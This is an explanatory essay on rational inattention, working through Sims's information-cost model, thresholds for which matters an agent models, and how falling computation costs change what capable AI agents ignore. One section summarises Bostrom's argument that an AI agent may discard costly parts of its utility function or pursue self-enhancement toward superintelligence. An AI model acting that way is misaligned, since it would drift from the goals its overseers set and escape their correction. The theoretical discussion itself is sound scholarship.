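# Falling costs of computation and whether rational inattention fades as AI capability grows

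## Why a capable agent might choose not to know

Rational inattention means not modeling something, or modeling it only roughly, because more accuracy would take more resources than it is worth to the agent. The economist Christopher Sims developed the theory in the early 2000s, partly to explain why people and firms react so slowly to news that anyone can look up. In this literature, an agent is anything that chooses actions to pursue goals, so the theory covers shoppers and central banks and can be extended to software.

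The theory of rational inattention starts from the difference between having access to information and having taken it in. Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021) observe in their review of the field, *Rational Inattention*, that a person may have access to the whole internet and still process very little of it. Herbert Simon made the same point in 1971, when he wrote that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention".

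If an agent ignores things because learning them takes a lot of effort, it is partly right to expect it to ignore less as it becomes more capable and learning gets easier. How far this is right depends on what "less" means and on some definitions that are easiest to see with numbers.

### What knowing is worth and what it costs

Suppose an employer has one applicant for a post, and he is equally likely to be worth $10,000 more or $10,000 less to the firm than an empty post. Hiring him without knowing which is worth nothing on average. If the employer could find out for certain, she would hire him only in the good case, and her expected gain would be half of $10,000, or $5,000. This $5,000 is the value of information, which is how much better an agent expects to do by deciding with the information than without it.

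If the applicant instead has excellent references, the chance of the good case is 90%. Hiring him without more information is then worth $8,000 on average, and hiring with full knowledge is worth $9,000, so the same information is worth only $1,000. If the employer were already certain, the information would be worth nothing, because nothing she learned could change her decision.

Economists write the marginal cost of information as λ (lambda), the amount of payoff the agent gives up for one more unit of information. Information is usually measured by how much a signal reduces uncertainty on average, and one bit is enough to settle an even yes-or-no question. The agent chooses what to learn to maximize its expected payoff minus λ times the amount of information. Suppose a bit costs this employer $4,000 in reading and interviewing time. She does best to investigate the evenly balanced applicant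 until she is about 85% sure either way, and to hire the well-referenced applicant without investigating. One in ten such hires will turn out badly, but she has no reason to regret the policy, because any investigation would have cost more than it saved.

Thinking takes time and computation even when an agent already has the facts. Metareasoning is deciding how much to think, and about what. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025), a paper on language models, defines the value of a computation as how much it is expected to improve the decision, minus the cost of deliberating.

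Reasoning models, which are language models that write out intermediate steps before they answer, face this problem constantly because every token (a word or fragment of a word) takes time and money to produce. *MetaCtrl* (2026) gives the stopping rule that more computation is worthwhile only while its expected benefit outweighs its cost. A model overthinks if it continues past that point and underthinks if it stops before it. According to *Steering thinking*, Anthropic's guide for developers, Claude models already decide whether to think about a request and how much. Anthropic also notes, in guidance for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, that the model may skip thinking on simpler problems at lower effort settings.

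An agent that can choose what to ignore may still choose badly. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, gave seven reasoning models exams of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics questions, with the points for each question visible and one token budget for the whole exam. A sensible candidate would prioritise questions that offer many points for little work, but the models mostly worked through the questions in order. On the 20-question exams, the effort a question received had a correlation of only 0.11 with its point value and −0.48 with its position, meaning that later questions tended to get less. Five of the seven were open-weight models with at most 32 billion parameters, so stronger systems may do better. But these models ignored much of the exam mostly because they never reached it, which is a reason to be careful about calling an agent's inattention rational.

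### The expectation that inattention fades

Maćkowiak and colleagues explain that, in the economic theory, an agent's actions track the state of the world more closely when the cost of information, λ, is lower. Higher stakes, meaning a larger change in payoff when the agent is wrong, have the same effect.

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro carries this expectation much further. *Autonomous systems will be approximately rational* (2013) begins with an ideal agent that has a utility function, which scores outcomes, and a prior probability distribution, which expresses its beliefs about what would follow from each course of action. At every step the agent considers every series of observations that might follow and takes the action with the highest expected utility, so it overlooks nothing that bears on its goals. But with S possible observations, A possible actions and N time steps, the straightforward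 calculation takes on the order of N × S^N × A^N operations. Even a very small world with ten observations, ten actions and ten steps would require about 10²¹.

Real systems therefore have to approximate. Omohundro calls a system "rationally shaped" if it comes as close to the ideal as its computing resources allow, and he argues that the best design changes in a regular order as those resources grow. A set of slides by Omohundro gives toy worlds for the early stages:

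- An agent lives on a line with food at the left end and shocks at the right. It needs no senses at all, because always moving left is optimal.
- An agent on a grid does well with a fixed table of reactions that steer it towards the food and away from the shocks. This is stimulus and response.
- An agent with two levers, each of which pays out with an unknown probability, has to learn. It tries both for a while and then sticks with the one it believes is better.

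As computation increases, systems gain episodic memory (a record of particular past events) and deliberation, in which they build models of their surroundings and reason about them. Next they gain metareasoning, for which Omohundro's examples include time management and delegating. They then become able to model and improve themselves, and the last stage is full rationality.

Each stage accounts for something the previous one left out. The agent on the line represents nothing. The lever-puller keeps estimates of two probabilities, and the deliberating agent has a world model, an internal representation of how its surroundings work and respond to its actions. If agents become more capable by moving through these stages, their inattention should decrease along the way, and a fully rational agent would have no inattention caused by computing too little.

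Omohundro's sequence calls for some caution because he derives it from an idealised model and does not measure it in real systems. Even a fully rational agent that has thought everything through would also still lack the observations it never made. For actual systems, Omohundro conjectures only that self-improvement leads them towards good approximations to the optimal mind "for their computational resources", which leaves open how much those resources will let them model.

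His own leading example is a machine that deliberately ignores some threats. Iron Dome, Israel's missile defence system, fires two $50,000 interceptors at each rocket it intercepts, and the rockets often cost a few hundred dollars. Shooting down a rocket that is likely to land harmlessly in a field is not worth the expense. Better computation would help the system identify which rockets to ignore, but it would still ignore them.

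### Knowledge that is not worth having

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) applies similar reasoning to knowledge. He describes intermediate goals that almost any intelligent agent would adopt, whatever it ultimately wants, including cognitive enhancement. Agents will tend to want better reasoning because it leads to better decisions, and they will tend to value many kinds of information for similar reasons.

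Bostrom then limits the claim. In formal models the value of information is never negative, but it is zero for information that will never affect a decision, so an agent that does not care about knowledge for its own sake has no general reason to pursue such information. He illustrates this with "Dutch books", sets of bets that a clever bookmaker can use to make a sure profit from anyone whose beliefs violate the rules of probability. An agent that expects to meet no such bookmakers, or that never bets, loses little by being somewhat inconsistent and saves the effort of correcting its beliefs.

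When knowledge is costly to acquire, store or process, Bostrom goes a step further: the agent may prefer to have less of it, and less intelligence too. His example from nature is the sea squirt. Its larva swims about until it finds a suitable rock, fixes itself there for good and then digests part of its own brain. He applies the same accounting to an agent's goals. If some part of a utility function is expensive to keep and very unlikely ever to matter, the agent has a reason to throw it away. (He also allows for strategic reasons to remain ignorant, which have to do with how other agents respond to what one knows.)

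His most instructive case is the agent with access to reliable expert advice, which "may have little need for its own intelligence and knowledge". Suppose the employer with the evenly balanced applicant in the earlier example has a recruiter whose verdicts are always right. Knowing whether the applicant is any good is still worth $5,000 to her, but once she has the verdict, reading the CV herself is worth nothing because it cannot change what she does. If the recruiter is sometimes wrong, or if she cannot tell a good recruiter from a bad one, reading it herself regains some of its value.

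Language models can also be designed to store less knowledge. *Andrej Karpathy on LLM cognitive deficits*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Karpathy, an AI researcher, on the "cognitive core", a model of a few billion parameters that gives up as much encyclopedic knowledge as it can in exchange for capability. Such a model would rely on outside sources for facts that larger models store, so the number of facts it stores would be a poor measure of how well it could act.

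Bostrom does describe conditions under which an agent would hardly ever stop trying to learn more. If its goals are fairly unbounded and it is in a position to become the first superintelligence, it would place a very high value on improving its own mind. Even a modest goal can lead to endless checking. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then test repeatedly whether there really are 32. Each test would be worth almost nothing, but the agent would keep testing as long as no other action offered a higher expected utility.

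### A direction and a stopping rule

Omohundro's and Bostrom's claims are compatible, as the employer example shows. At $4,000 a bit, the employer does not investigate an applicant who is 90% likely to be good, but she does once the price falls below about $3,150. For an applicant who is 99% likely to be good, the price must fall to about $1,500, and an applicant she is certain about is not worth investigating at any price. As Omohundro describes, she attends to more as information gets cheaper. But there is still a point at every price beyond which she should stop, which is Bostrom's claim. The two claims would conflict only if someone took Omohundro's to mean that the stopping point disappears.

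Omohundro's sequence counts against that reading, because metareasoning comes late in it. Simple systems ignore most of the world because they cannot do otherwise, while a system that can reason about its own reasoning can ignore things deliberately. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) supports this with experiments on AI agents, which are language models that carry out long tasks in many steps. An agent with more computation has more choices about how to use it. Agents built with an explicit step for making those choices beat the matched alternatives at the main budget settings on four benchmarks with three frontier models. They often kept improving with larger budgets where agents without this step levelled off, so deciding what to work on mattered more as budgets grew.

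### Four things that "fading" could mean

The claim that an agent's inattention is fading can mean that the agent attends to more matters, ignores a smaller share of the world, loses less in total from its ignorance, or no longer has particular gaps in its knowledge. People easily switch between these claims, but evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

Even in an exam, an agent can attend to more questions while ignoring a larger share of them. Among the open-weight models that Fan and colleagues ran on their own machines, the average number of questions that received substantial work rose from 4.0 to 8.1 as the exams grew from 5 questions to 20. Coverage fell from 80% to 40%, so the share of questions ignored tripled. This doesn't measure the effect of capability, because the exam length was what changed and the models were poor at choosing questions. It does show that the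 share an agent ignores depends as much on how much there is to attend to as on how much the agent can handle.

Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), in a passage quoted in DBx's *Quotation of the Day 2190* (2017), that the more people know, the smaller the share of that knowledge any one mind can absorb. This share is ill-defined because it depends on how one divides the world into separate matters. If every grain of sand on a beach counts as one, anyone looks hopelessly ignorant, but that ignorance does them no harm.

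Cost is therefore the better guide to whether ignorance harms an agent, but it may not fall when the other measures improve. Suppose the employer fills ten posts with applicants who are 90% likely to be good, and information costs $4,000 a bit. She investigates none of them, and her expected loss compared with perfect knowledge is $1,000 each, or $10,000 in total. If the price halves, she investigates all ten, and her expected loss on them drops to about $3,000. But suppose her firm has also grown, and she fills a hundred more posts with applicants who are 99% likely to be good. She rightly investigates none of these, at an expected loss of $100 each, which brings her total to about $13,000. She now attends to more matters and ignores a smaller share of them, yet her ignorance costs her more. If the firm had stayed the same size, her loss would have fallen.

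Gaps in what an agent knows can also move while their number and the harm they do stay much the same. Maćkowiak and colleagues describe a bank customer who watches her balance closely when it is negative, because the bank then charges high fees, and otherwise keeps only a rough idea of it. If the bank began to charge for large positive balances instead, her attention would shift, leaving a new gap where she used to look most carefully. They also point out that drivers have had years to learn where to look for traffic signs, but are unlikely to pick out the right information at once when the car in front bursts a tyre and spins. They therefore expect the theory to fit repeated decisions better than sudden, unfamiliar ones. A driver's habits of attention can be very good on average and still miss important information in an emergency.

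## Which matters are worth modeling at a given price

If an applicant is 90% likely to be good, the employer in the earlier example investigates only when information costs less than about $3,150 per bit. *Implications of rational inattention* (Sims, 2003) proposed the model that produces this cut-off. The model can handle any number of matters at once, so it also shows how quickly an agent's ignorance shrinks as information gets cheaper.

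### Sims's model of attention

Sims treats an agent as a communication channel with limited capacity, like a telephone line. The state of the world goes in at one end and actions come out at the other. The channel's capacity limits how accurately the actions can reflect the world, and the agent chooses what to send through it.

In the benchmark model that Maćkowiak and colleagues set out, the agent starts with a prior belief about the state and chooses a signal about it, at a cost that depends on the information the signal carries. It can choose any signal, including one that is precise about some possibilities and vague about others. It then updates its belief and takes the action that looks best. Distinguishing between two signals that lead to the same action would be a waste, so the best signal amounts to a recommended action. The agent therefore decides how closely its actions should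 follow the state.

Mutual information measures how closely an action tracks the state. It is defined using entropy, a measure of uncertainty. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, while a toss that comes up heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits. The mutual information between a state and an action is the entropy of the state minus the average entropy that remains for someone who sees the action. For a fair coin toss, it ranges from zero bits if the action is independent of the toss to one bit if the action always matches it.

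This measure explains why the employer with the evenly balanced applicant stops short of full certainty. At $4,000 a bit, settling the question would leave her $1,000 ahead. Stopping at about 85% certainty takes about 0.39 bits, which cost about $1,560, and brings an average gain of about $3,500, so she keeps about $1,940.

In symbols, let x be the state, y the action and U(y, x) the payoff. The agent chooses how y depends on x in order to maximize

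E[U(y, x)] − λ I(y; x)

where E stands for the average and I(y; x) is the mutual information. The agent can choose only its own behavior, so x must keep the probabilities that the prior gives it. The formulas below use natural logarithms, which measure information in nats. A nat is about 1.44 bits, so $4,000 a bit is about $5,770 a nat.

At the optimum, the probability of taking action y in state x is proportional to p(y) × e^(U(y, x)/λ), where p(y) is how often the agent takes that action overall. Payoffs therefore affect behavior only through their ratio to λ. The employer stands to gain or lose $10,000, so the formula implies that she should investigate until the odds that she is right are e^(10,000/λ) to one. At $5,770 a nat, those odds are about 5.7 to 1, or an 85% chance of being right. If the odds are already better than this, she should not investigate. An applicant who is 90% likely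 to be good starts at 9 to 1, so he is worth investigating only if λ is below 10,000/ln 9, which is about $4,550 a nat or $3,150 a bit.

### The threshold for a single matter

Many matters are quantities, such as a cost or a distance, and the agent has to decide how precisely to know them. In an example from Maćkowiak and colleagues, a manager sets a price without knowing exactly what the product costs to make. Her prior for the cost is Gaussian (a bell curve) with variance σ². Her loss grows with the square of her mistake, so if variance D remains after she looks into the cost, her expected loss is wD, where w stands for the stakes.

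Reducing the variance from σ² to D takes ½ ln(σ²/D) nats, so each halving of the typical error costs one bit. The manager chooses D to minimize

wD + (λ/2) ln(σ²/D), with D no larger than σ².

Removing a little more variance always saves her w per unit. The cost per unit is λ/(2D), which rises as D shrinks, because the last traces of error are the most expensive to remove. The two are equal when D = λ/(2w). If this is larger than σ², she already knows more than she would pay to know, so she buys nothing and D stays at σ². Her remaining error is therefore

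D = the smaller of σ² and λ/(2w)

and she ignores the matter whenever wσ² is at most λ/2. The product wσ² is what she expects to lose if she never looks at the matter.

In the pricing example, w is the harm done by setting the wrong price, multiplied by the square of how much the best price changes when the cost changes. A matter that moves the best price a tenth as much as another therefore has a hundredth of the stakes. An agent can rationally ignore a matter because mistakes do little harm, because the matter has little effect on what the agent should do, or because the agent already knows it well enough.

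Attention also increases gradually as wσ² rises above the threshold of λ/2. Maćkowiak and colleagues show that the agent's action responds to the true state with a strength of 1 − λ/(2wσ²), where 1 is a full response and 0 is none. Just above the threshold, the agent models the matter very roughly and relies mostly on its prior.

### Many matters at one price

If the matters are independent and the price of information is the same for all of them, the agent can apply this rule to each matter separately. Information theorists call this procedure reverse water-filling. One can picture each matter as a column of height wσ², with a line across all the columns at λ/2. The agent cuts taller columns down to the line and leaves shorter ones alone, so its remaining loss is λ/2 on every matter it attends to. Miao, Wu and Young (2022), in *Supplement to "Multivariate Rational Inattention"*, prove that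 when matters are correlated, the same threshold applies to independent combinations of them.

*Choosing what to pay attention to* (Fulton 2022) works through an example in which matters become worth modeling one at a time. A monopolist sells in two markets and is unsure of its production cost and of the demand in each market. Everything it might learn can be described by three independent combinations of these unknowns: the best average price, the difference in demand between the markets, and a third combination that doesn't affect the best prices. In Fulton's numerical version, the thresholds for the first two are 3 and 2. (His threshold is λ where the one above is λ/2, because he halves the loss from each error.)

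When information costs more than 3, the firm sets its prices from prior knowledge alone. Between 2 and 3, it learns about overall conditions and charges the same price in both markets. Below 2, it also learns how the markets differ and charges a different price in each. The remaining combination is never worth learning, however low the cost of information falls.

Fulton also considers a case where demand turns out higher than expected in one market and lower in the other. While the firm can still set only one price, better information leads it to raise that price in both markets. Its expected total profit rises, but its expected profit in the weaker market falls until information becomes cheap enough for it to treat the two markets separately. Cheaper information therefore improves the agent's overall expected result, but not every part of it at every stage.

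### A world with a long tail

An example with a million independent matters shows what a large fall in price does. The matters are ranked by importance, and wσ² is 1/i² for the i-th, so the agent expects to lose 1 by ignoring the first, 1/4 by ignoring the second, and one trillionth by ignoring the last. If it ignores them all, it expects to lose about 1.645 in total.

At λ = 0.02, the threshold λ/2 is 0.01, which equals the importance of the tenth matter. The agent responds to the first matter at 99% of full strength, to the fifth at 75% and to the ninth at 19%. It loses 0.01 on each of the first ten matters, or 0.1 in total, and about 0.095 on all the rest combined, so its total loss is about 0.195.

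If λ falls a hundredfold to 0.0002, the threshold moves to the hundredth matter. The agent now loses 0.0001 on each of the first hundred matters and about 0.010 on the rest combined, so its total loss falls by nine-tenths, to about 0.020. The share of the world it ignores hardly changes, from 99.999% to 99.99%, so that share is a poor measure of how much the agent gains from the lower λ.

More than half of the improvement comes from modeling the top ten matters more accurately, though they receive only about a quarter of the additional information. The rest goes to matters that the agent used to ignore. When the price falls a hundredfold, the agent's total use of information grows only twelvefold, from about 11 bits to about 140, so it spends less on information than before.

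These results depend on how quickly importance declines down the ranking. Suppose the matter ranked i has wσ² = 1/iᵃ. The threshold is then at rank (2/λ)^(1/a), and a hundredfold fall in λ multiplies this rank by 100^(1/a). A small exponent means a thick tail, in which the minor matters together have a lot of importance. The table shows the effect of a hundredfold fall in λ, from 0.02 to 0.0002, for three exponents in a world of a million matters.

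| Loss if ignored (wσ²) | Position of the threshold | Share ignored | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/i⁴ (thin tail) | just past the 3rd matter → the 10th | 99.9997% → 99.999% | 0.037 → 0.0013 |
| 1/i² | 10th → 100th | 99.999% → 99.99% | 0.195 → 0.020 |
| 1/i (thick tail) | 100th → 10,000th | 99.99% → 99% | 10.2 → 5.6 |

In the thick-tailed world, the agent's attention spreads fastest but its loss falls most slowly. With an exponent of 1, the matters ranked 10th to 100th are together worth about as much as those ranked 100th to 1,000th, and the same holds for each later tenfold range. The agent attends to a hundred times as many matters as before and still bears more than half of its earlier loss. In the thin-tailed world, it attends to only seven more matters, yet its loss falls by a factor of almost thirty. The theory does not determine which exponent fits a real agent's environment,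 so it alone cannot predict how much a given fall in price is worth.

The example also assumes that the agent is right about how important each matter is. Both w and σ² describe what the agent believes. Maćkowiak and colleagues point out that the theory works just as well with mistaken beliefs, but that the mistakes can do more harm because they also misdirect attention. Suppose the agent with the 1/i² ranking thinks the 50th matter is worth 0.0004 when it is worth 0.5. At λ = 0.02 the agent ignores it, and loses more than twice as much from this as from all its other ignorance. Because it never looks at the matter, it also cannot discover its mistake.

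### What happens as the price approaches zero

In a finite world, the agent attends to everything that affects its payoff once the price is low enough. In the million-matter world where the i-th matter has importance 1/i², that price is two trillionths, or one ten-billionth of 0.02. Cutting the price further only makes the agent more accurate.

As the price falls, the agent avoids nearly all of the loss while it still ignores most of its world. When the threshold reaches the 10,000th matter, the agent ignores 99% of its world but has already avoided about 99.99% of the 1.645 it would lose by ignoring everything. Further price cuts lead it to model more matters but reduce its loss very little.

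When there are infinitely many matters, an agent will attend to any given matter with positive stakes once the price falls low enough, but at every price above zero it attends to a finite number and ignores the rest. If the importance of the i-th matter falls as 1/i², the total loss from ignored matters still approaches zero as the price does, because the matters beyond the threshold add up to less and less. If the exponent is 1 or lower, the ignored matters add up to an infinite loss at any positive price, however low.

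People approach full knowledge as the price of information falls, even when their uncertainty does not follow a bell curve. *Rational Inattention: A Research Agenda* (Sims, 2006) works through the case of a person who must divide her wealth between two periods without knowing exactly how much she has. With full knowledge, she would spend half in each period. As the price of information falls, her spending gets closer to half of her true wealth.

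Sims also considers a risk-neutral person who would rather spend everything now. She attends to her wealth only to find out how much she can spend before the money runs out. As information gets cheaper, she too comes closer to the fully informed choice. For her this means saving less, whereas the first person saves extra at high prices as a precaution against their own ignorance. What an agent leaves unknown, and which way this biases its actions, therefore depends on what it wants.

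### Higher stakes and lower prices

Multiplying all stakes by k has the same effect on attention as dividing λ by k. The agent maximizes k × E[U] − λI, which equals k × (E[U] − (λ/k) I), and the k outside the brackets does not affect which choice is best. In the Gaussian case, the remaining error is the smaller of σ² and λ/(2kw) either way. An agent whose every mistake matters a hundred times as much therefore pays the same attention as one that gets its information at a hundredth of the price.

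In the 1/i² world, a hundredfold fall in price reduced the agent's loss due to ignorance from 0.195 to 0.020. A hundredfold rise in stakes also moves the threshold to the hundredth matter, but it raises the loss to about 2.0. The agent still loses 0.01 on each matter it attends to, but it now attends to a hundred of them, and it loses a hundred times as much as before on each matter it still ignores.

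If the price falls a hundredfold and the stakes rise a hundredfold, the agent attends to about a thousand matters instead of ten, and its loss is about 0.200, almost the same as at the start. The loss in this world is roughly the square root of 2λk, so a rise in stakes cancels an equal fall in price.

The equivalence also requires that the agent can acquire as much information as it wants. In Sims's original model, the agent has a fixed capacity, and λ is the shadow price of that capacity, or the value to the agent of one more unit. Raising all stakes a hundredfold raises the shadow price a hundredfold but doesn't change the agent's attention, because its capacity is already fully used and the relative importance of the matters is the same. To extend its attention from the tenth matter to the hundredth, the agent needs about twelve times the capacity, or 140 bits instead of 11. Experiments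 test this part of the theory by measuring whether people and AI systems become more accurate when more is at stake.

### When a bit is the wrong unit

All of these calculations assume that every bit has the same price. Maćkowiak and colleagues defend this as a benchmark for information that is already available and that the agent can have in whatever form suits it. When the message is encoded as efficiently as possible, mutual information is proportional to the average number of symbols the agent has to take in. If each symbol takes the same time or effort, the average time or effort is therefore proportional to the number of bits.

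The defense is weaker when the agent has to gather the information itself. Maćkowiak and colleagues discuss experiments in which people judge which of two colors of ball is more common. A split of 49 to 51 is much harder to judge than a split of 10 to 90, although the answer is one bit in both cases. The two cases would take equal effort if someone who knew the answer could tell them.

Sims (2006) gives a more extreme comparison. A drug company's chief executive might approve a clinical trial of a new drug, commission a focus group to choose between two packages, or step outside to see if it is raining. If each question is evenly balanced, each answer provides one bit, but the costs of getting the answers are unrelated. The computation needed to answer a yes-or-no question varies in the same way. Finding out whether White can force a win from a given chess position may take a glance or an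 enormous search.

The threshold can accommodate this if each matter has its own price λᵢ, so that the agent ignores matter i when wσ² is at most λᵢ/2. A fall in the price of one kind of information then lowers the threshold only for matters the agent can learn about in that way. Some information is also indivisible. Maćkowiak and colleagues repeat Sims's example of an oil prospector who has to drill a test well to find out anything. If the well costs F and settles the question, he drills when the answer is worth more than F, and he can't become only slightly better informed at any price.

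Other information cannot be bought at all. Sims observes that sophisticated traders are uncertain mostly because they lack facts that are not freely available, so processing the information they already receive better would not remove most of their uncertainty.

### How strongly attention responds

Even when an agent can buy any amount of information, the way its cost rises with accuracy affects how strongly the agent reacts to incentives. Csaba (2021), in *Attention Elasticities and Invariant Information Costs*, measures this reaction with attention elasticity. The employer who pays $4,000 a bit believes an applicant has an 85% chance of being good when she hires him and a 15% chance when she turns him down, a ratio of about 5.7. Attention elasticity is the proportional rate at which such a ratio grows as the payoff from one action rises, with the payoff measured in units of the information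 price.

When mutual information determines the cost, as in Sims's model, this elasticity is always exactly one. The ratio equals e raised to the power of the payoff difference divided by λ, so each increase of λ in that difference multiplies the ratio by e, or about 2.72, however large the difference already is. If the employer's possible gain and loss both rise by $5,770, she investigates until she is 94% sure, and if they rise by another $5,770, until she is 98% sure. She never becomes completely certain, because that would take an infinite payoff or a price of zero.

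The elasticity equals one partly because of the choice of units. Csaba shows that rescaling the information cost by a constant changes the elasticity to another constant. The substantive restriction is that the elasticity is the same at every level of stakes, which follows from a cost function that economists chose largely because it is easy to work with.

Csaba then examines a wider family of cost functions with a parameter α, which includes Sims's as the case α = 1. He applies them to a simple game in which the agent wins a prize for correctly guessing which of several equally likely states has occurred. When α is below one, attention responds more strongly to the prize than in Sims's model while the prize is small, and less strongly once the prize passes a certain size. When α is above one, the reverse is true. A large enough prize leads the agent to learn the state with complete certainty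 only when α is above one.

These differences affect any forecast of how fast errors disappear. Under Sims's cost function, halving λ squares the employer's odds of being right, from 5.7:1 to 32:1, so her chance of a wrong decision falls from 15% to 3%. In Csaba's guessing game, the same halving would improve the odds by less for an agent with α below one that already had a large prize at stake.

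## When cheaper information concentrates attention

In the example of a million matters, the agent works down a fixed list, adding matters as information becomes easier to acquire and never dropping any. This pattern relies on three conditions: the matters are independent, their stakes do not depend on what the agent knows, and the agent can acquire any amount of information in any form. Without these conditions, an agent that can acquire more information may concentrate on what it already studies, or stop considering a matter it used to consider.

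### When knowledge raises the stakes

A manager who sets a price without knowing her production cost gains less from each additional bit of information about that cost, so she is soon better off learning about something else.

An investor's stakes in an asset can instead grow as she studies it. *Information Acquisition and Under-Diversification* (Van Nieuwerburgh and Veldkamp, 2009) models an investor who decides which assets to research and then which to buy. Learning about an asset makes it less risky to her, so she expects to hold more of it. Further research then becomes more valuable, because what she learns applies to every share she owns.

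In one version of the model, the investor's benefit from studying an asset is proportional to the factor by which she increases the precision of her beliefs about it. Precision is the inverse of variance, so one bit of information, which halves the typical error, quadruples precision. If two assets look equally promising and her score is the sum of the two factors, she starts at 1 + 1 = 2. With two bits, she can score 4 + 4 = 8 by using one on each asset, or 16 + 1 = 17 by using both on the same asset. With four bits, an even split scores 16 + 16 = 32 and specialization scores 256 + 1 = 257.

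This investor uses all of her capacity to learn about one asset, however much capacity she has. Van Nieuwerburgh and Veldkamp show that she picks the asset with the highest squared Sharpe ratio, where the Sharpe ratio is an asset's expected return above the riskless rate divided by the standard deviation of that return. More capacity makes her portfolio less diversified.

The result depends on the investor's attitude to risk and on how information accumulates. If capacity provides more independent observations, each adding a fixed amount of precision, it favors assets she knows little about, because one more observation makes the largest proportional difference there. Under Sims's measure, capacity instead multiplies precision, which favors assets she already knows well. The table gives the outcomes for the cases Van Nieuwerburgh and Veldkamp work out.

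| Attitude to risk | Effect of capacity | What the investor studies |
|---|---|---|
| Aversion to a given gamble does not depend on wealth | Adds precision | More assets as capacity grows |
| Aversion to a given gamble does not depend on wealth | Multiplies precision | Any mix, since all are equally good |
| Same, but she prefers to resolve uncertainty early | Multiplies precision | One asset |
| Aversion to a given gamble falls as wealth rises | Multiplies precision | One asset |

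Even where specialization is the better strategy, growing capacity may first deepen it and then end it. Van Nieuwerburgh and Veldkamp mention a variant in which research can never remove some share of the risk. If that share is 10% in the example of two equal assets, specialization still beats an even split at two bits, by 7.4 to 6.2. At four bits the even split wins by 12.8 to 10.7, because the specialist has already learned nearly everything that anyone can learn about her one asset.

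In this model, the investor's capacity must also remain limited for an increase in it to concentrate her attention. Fulton points out that an investor who could buy unlimited information at a constant price per bit would buy perfect information. Each bit would quadruple her precision for the same price, so another bit would always be worth buying.

Van Nieuwerburgh and Veldkamp cite evidence that investors specialize. One study found that investors with concentrated portfolios outperform diversified ones by as much as 3% a year, and another found that funds with above-median industry concentration earn 1.1% a year more than the rest. This evidence is indirect because nobody observes research capacity, so Van Nieuwerburgh and Veldkamp infer it from high returns. Investors who are skilled for some other reason might also concentrate their holdings.

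### Learning about combinations

Van Nieuwerburgh and Veldkamp assume that each piece of research concerns a single asset. Fulton drops this restriction and lets the investor learn about any portfolio of assets. The investor then does best to learn about the return on the portfolio she would have held without any research. She buys more of that portfolio if the news is good and less if it is bad, but she never changes its composition, so she stays diversified however much information she can process.

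The investor still uses all her capacity to learn about a single quantity, which is now the return on a portfolio instead of one asset. With more capacity, she adjusts the size of her investment more strongly to what she learns but still studies nothing else. A diversified portfolio is therefore poor evidence of broad attention.

Fulton regards the two models as complementary. An investor in publicly traded shares may well be able to learn about a whole portfolio at once. This is less plausible for assets of very different types, such as a house and a patent, where the restriction to one asset at a time may be realistic.

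Correlation also affects how many things there are to learn about. Fulton's monopolist sells in two markets. If demand in the two markets is independent, the firm starts to learn about the best average price when information costs less than 3, and about the difference in demand when it costs less than 2. If demand always moves together, the threshold for the average price rises to 5, and there is no difference to learn about. If demand moves in exactly opposite directions, the firm learns about the difference first, below 4, and about the average price only below 1. Total demand is constant in this case, so the best average price depends only on the production cost.

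In every case the firm is unsure of its production cost and of the demand in each of its two markets. The cases differ in whether one or two combinations of these facts are useful to learn, and in the order the firm learns them. The threshold rule still works when applied to the combinations, but it can mislead when applied to the separate facts. A firm that has studied only the average price knows something about all three unknowns but none of them precisely, so it is unclear how many of them it ignores.

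### When a little information is worth nothing

The employer in the earlier examples can design any investigation she likes. Suppose instead she can only buy a test that classifies applicants as good or bad and is equally reliable for both. If an applicant is 90% likely to be good and fails a test that is 80% accurate, he is still 69% likely to be good, so she hires him. The test is worthless to her, and so is every test with an accuracy of 90% or less. A test that is 95% accurate is worth $500, and a perfect one is worth $1,000.

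At 90% accuracy, the test provides about 0.21 bits of information, nearly half of the 0.47 bits needed to settle the question, yet she would pay nothing for it. The economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1984 that this problem is fairly general. Under broad conditions, the first small amount of information does not improve a decision.

This gives the employer a reason to concentrate her attention on a few applicants. If she has ten such applicants and can acquire 0.94 bits of information in total, she can test two of them perfectly and gain $2,000 on average. If she spreads the same information evenly over all ten, no test is accurate enough to change a decision, and she gains nothing.

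She also responds abruptly when the price falls. If a test costs a fixed amount per bit, she buys none while the price is above about $2,180, but just below that she buys one that is 99% accurate. When she can design her own investigation, she starts at about $3,150 and does a little more each time the price falls. She might begin with a check that rarely finds a problem but is nearly always right when it does, so that even a small amount of information occasionally changes her decision. So if an agent can learn about something only through a fixed kind of test, the fact that it kept ignoring that thing as prices fell is weak evidence that it will continue to do so.

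### Options that drop out and return

In *Rational Inattention, Optimal Consideration Sets and Stochastic Choice*, Caplin, Dean and Leahy (2016) apply Sims's model to a shopper choosing one of several products. Her consideration set contains the products she has some chance of picking, which means she never picks a product outside it, whatever its true quality.

In their simplest case, the shopper considers more products as information gets cheaper. One of ten products is good and worth 1, the others are worth 0, and each product is 80% as likely to be the good one as the product before it. When λ, the unit cost of information, is 1, their formula implies that she considers three products and picks the good one about 31% of the time. If λ halves, she considers six and picks the good one about 49% of the time.

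The pattern changes when a safe product competes with risky ones. In another example, one product is worth 5.5 for certain, and five others are each equally likely to be worth 10 or 0.

- At λ = 30, information is too expensive, and the shopper always takes the safe product because 5.5 is better than an average of 5.
- At λ = 20, she considers all six. She takes the safe product almost regardless of the facts, as a way to save on information.
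- At λ = 2, she considers only the risky products. At least one of them is worth 10 in 31 cases out of 32, and she looks for it.
- At λ = 1, she considers all six again, because she can now afford to recognize the rare case in which every risky product is worthless.

The shopper stops choosing the safe product as information gets cheaper, then starts choosing it again when information gets cheaper still. She knows the safe product's value from the start, and the number of uncertain products she learns about rises from none to five and stays there, so cheaper information never reduces how many products she learns about. It also makes her better off on average, but at λ = 2 she passes over the safe product even when all five risky products are worthless.

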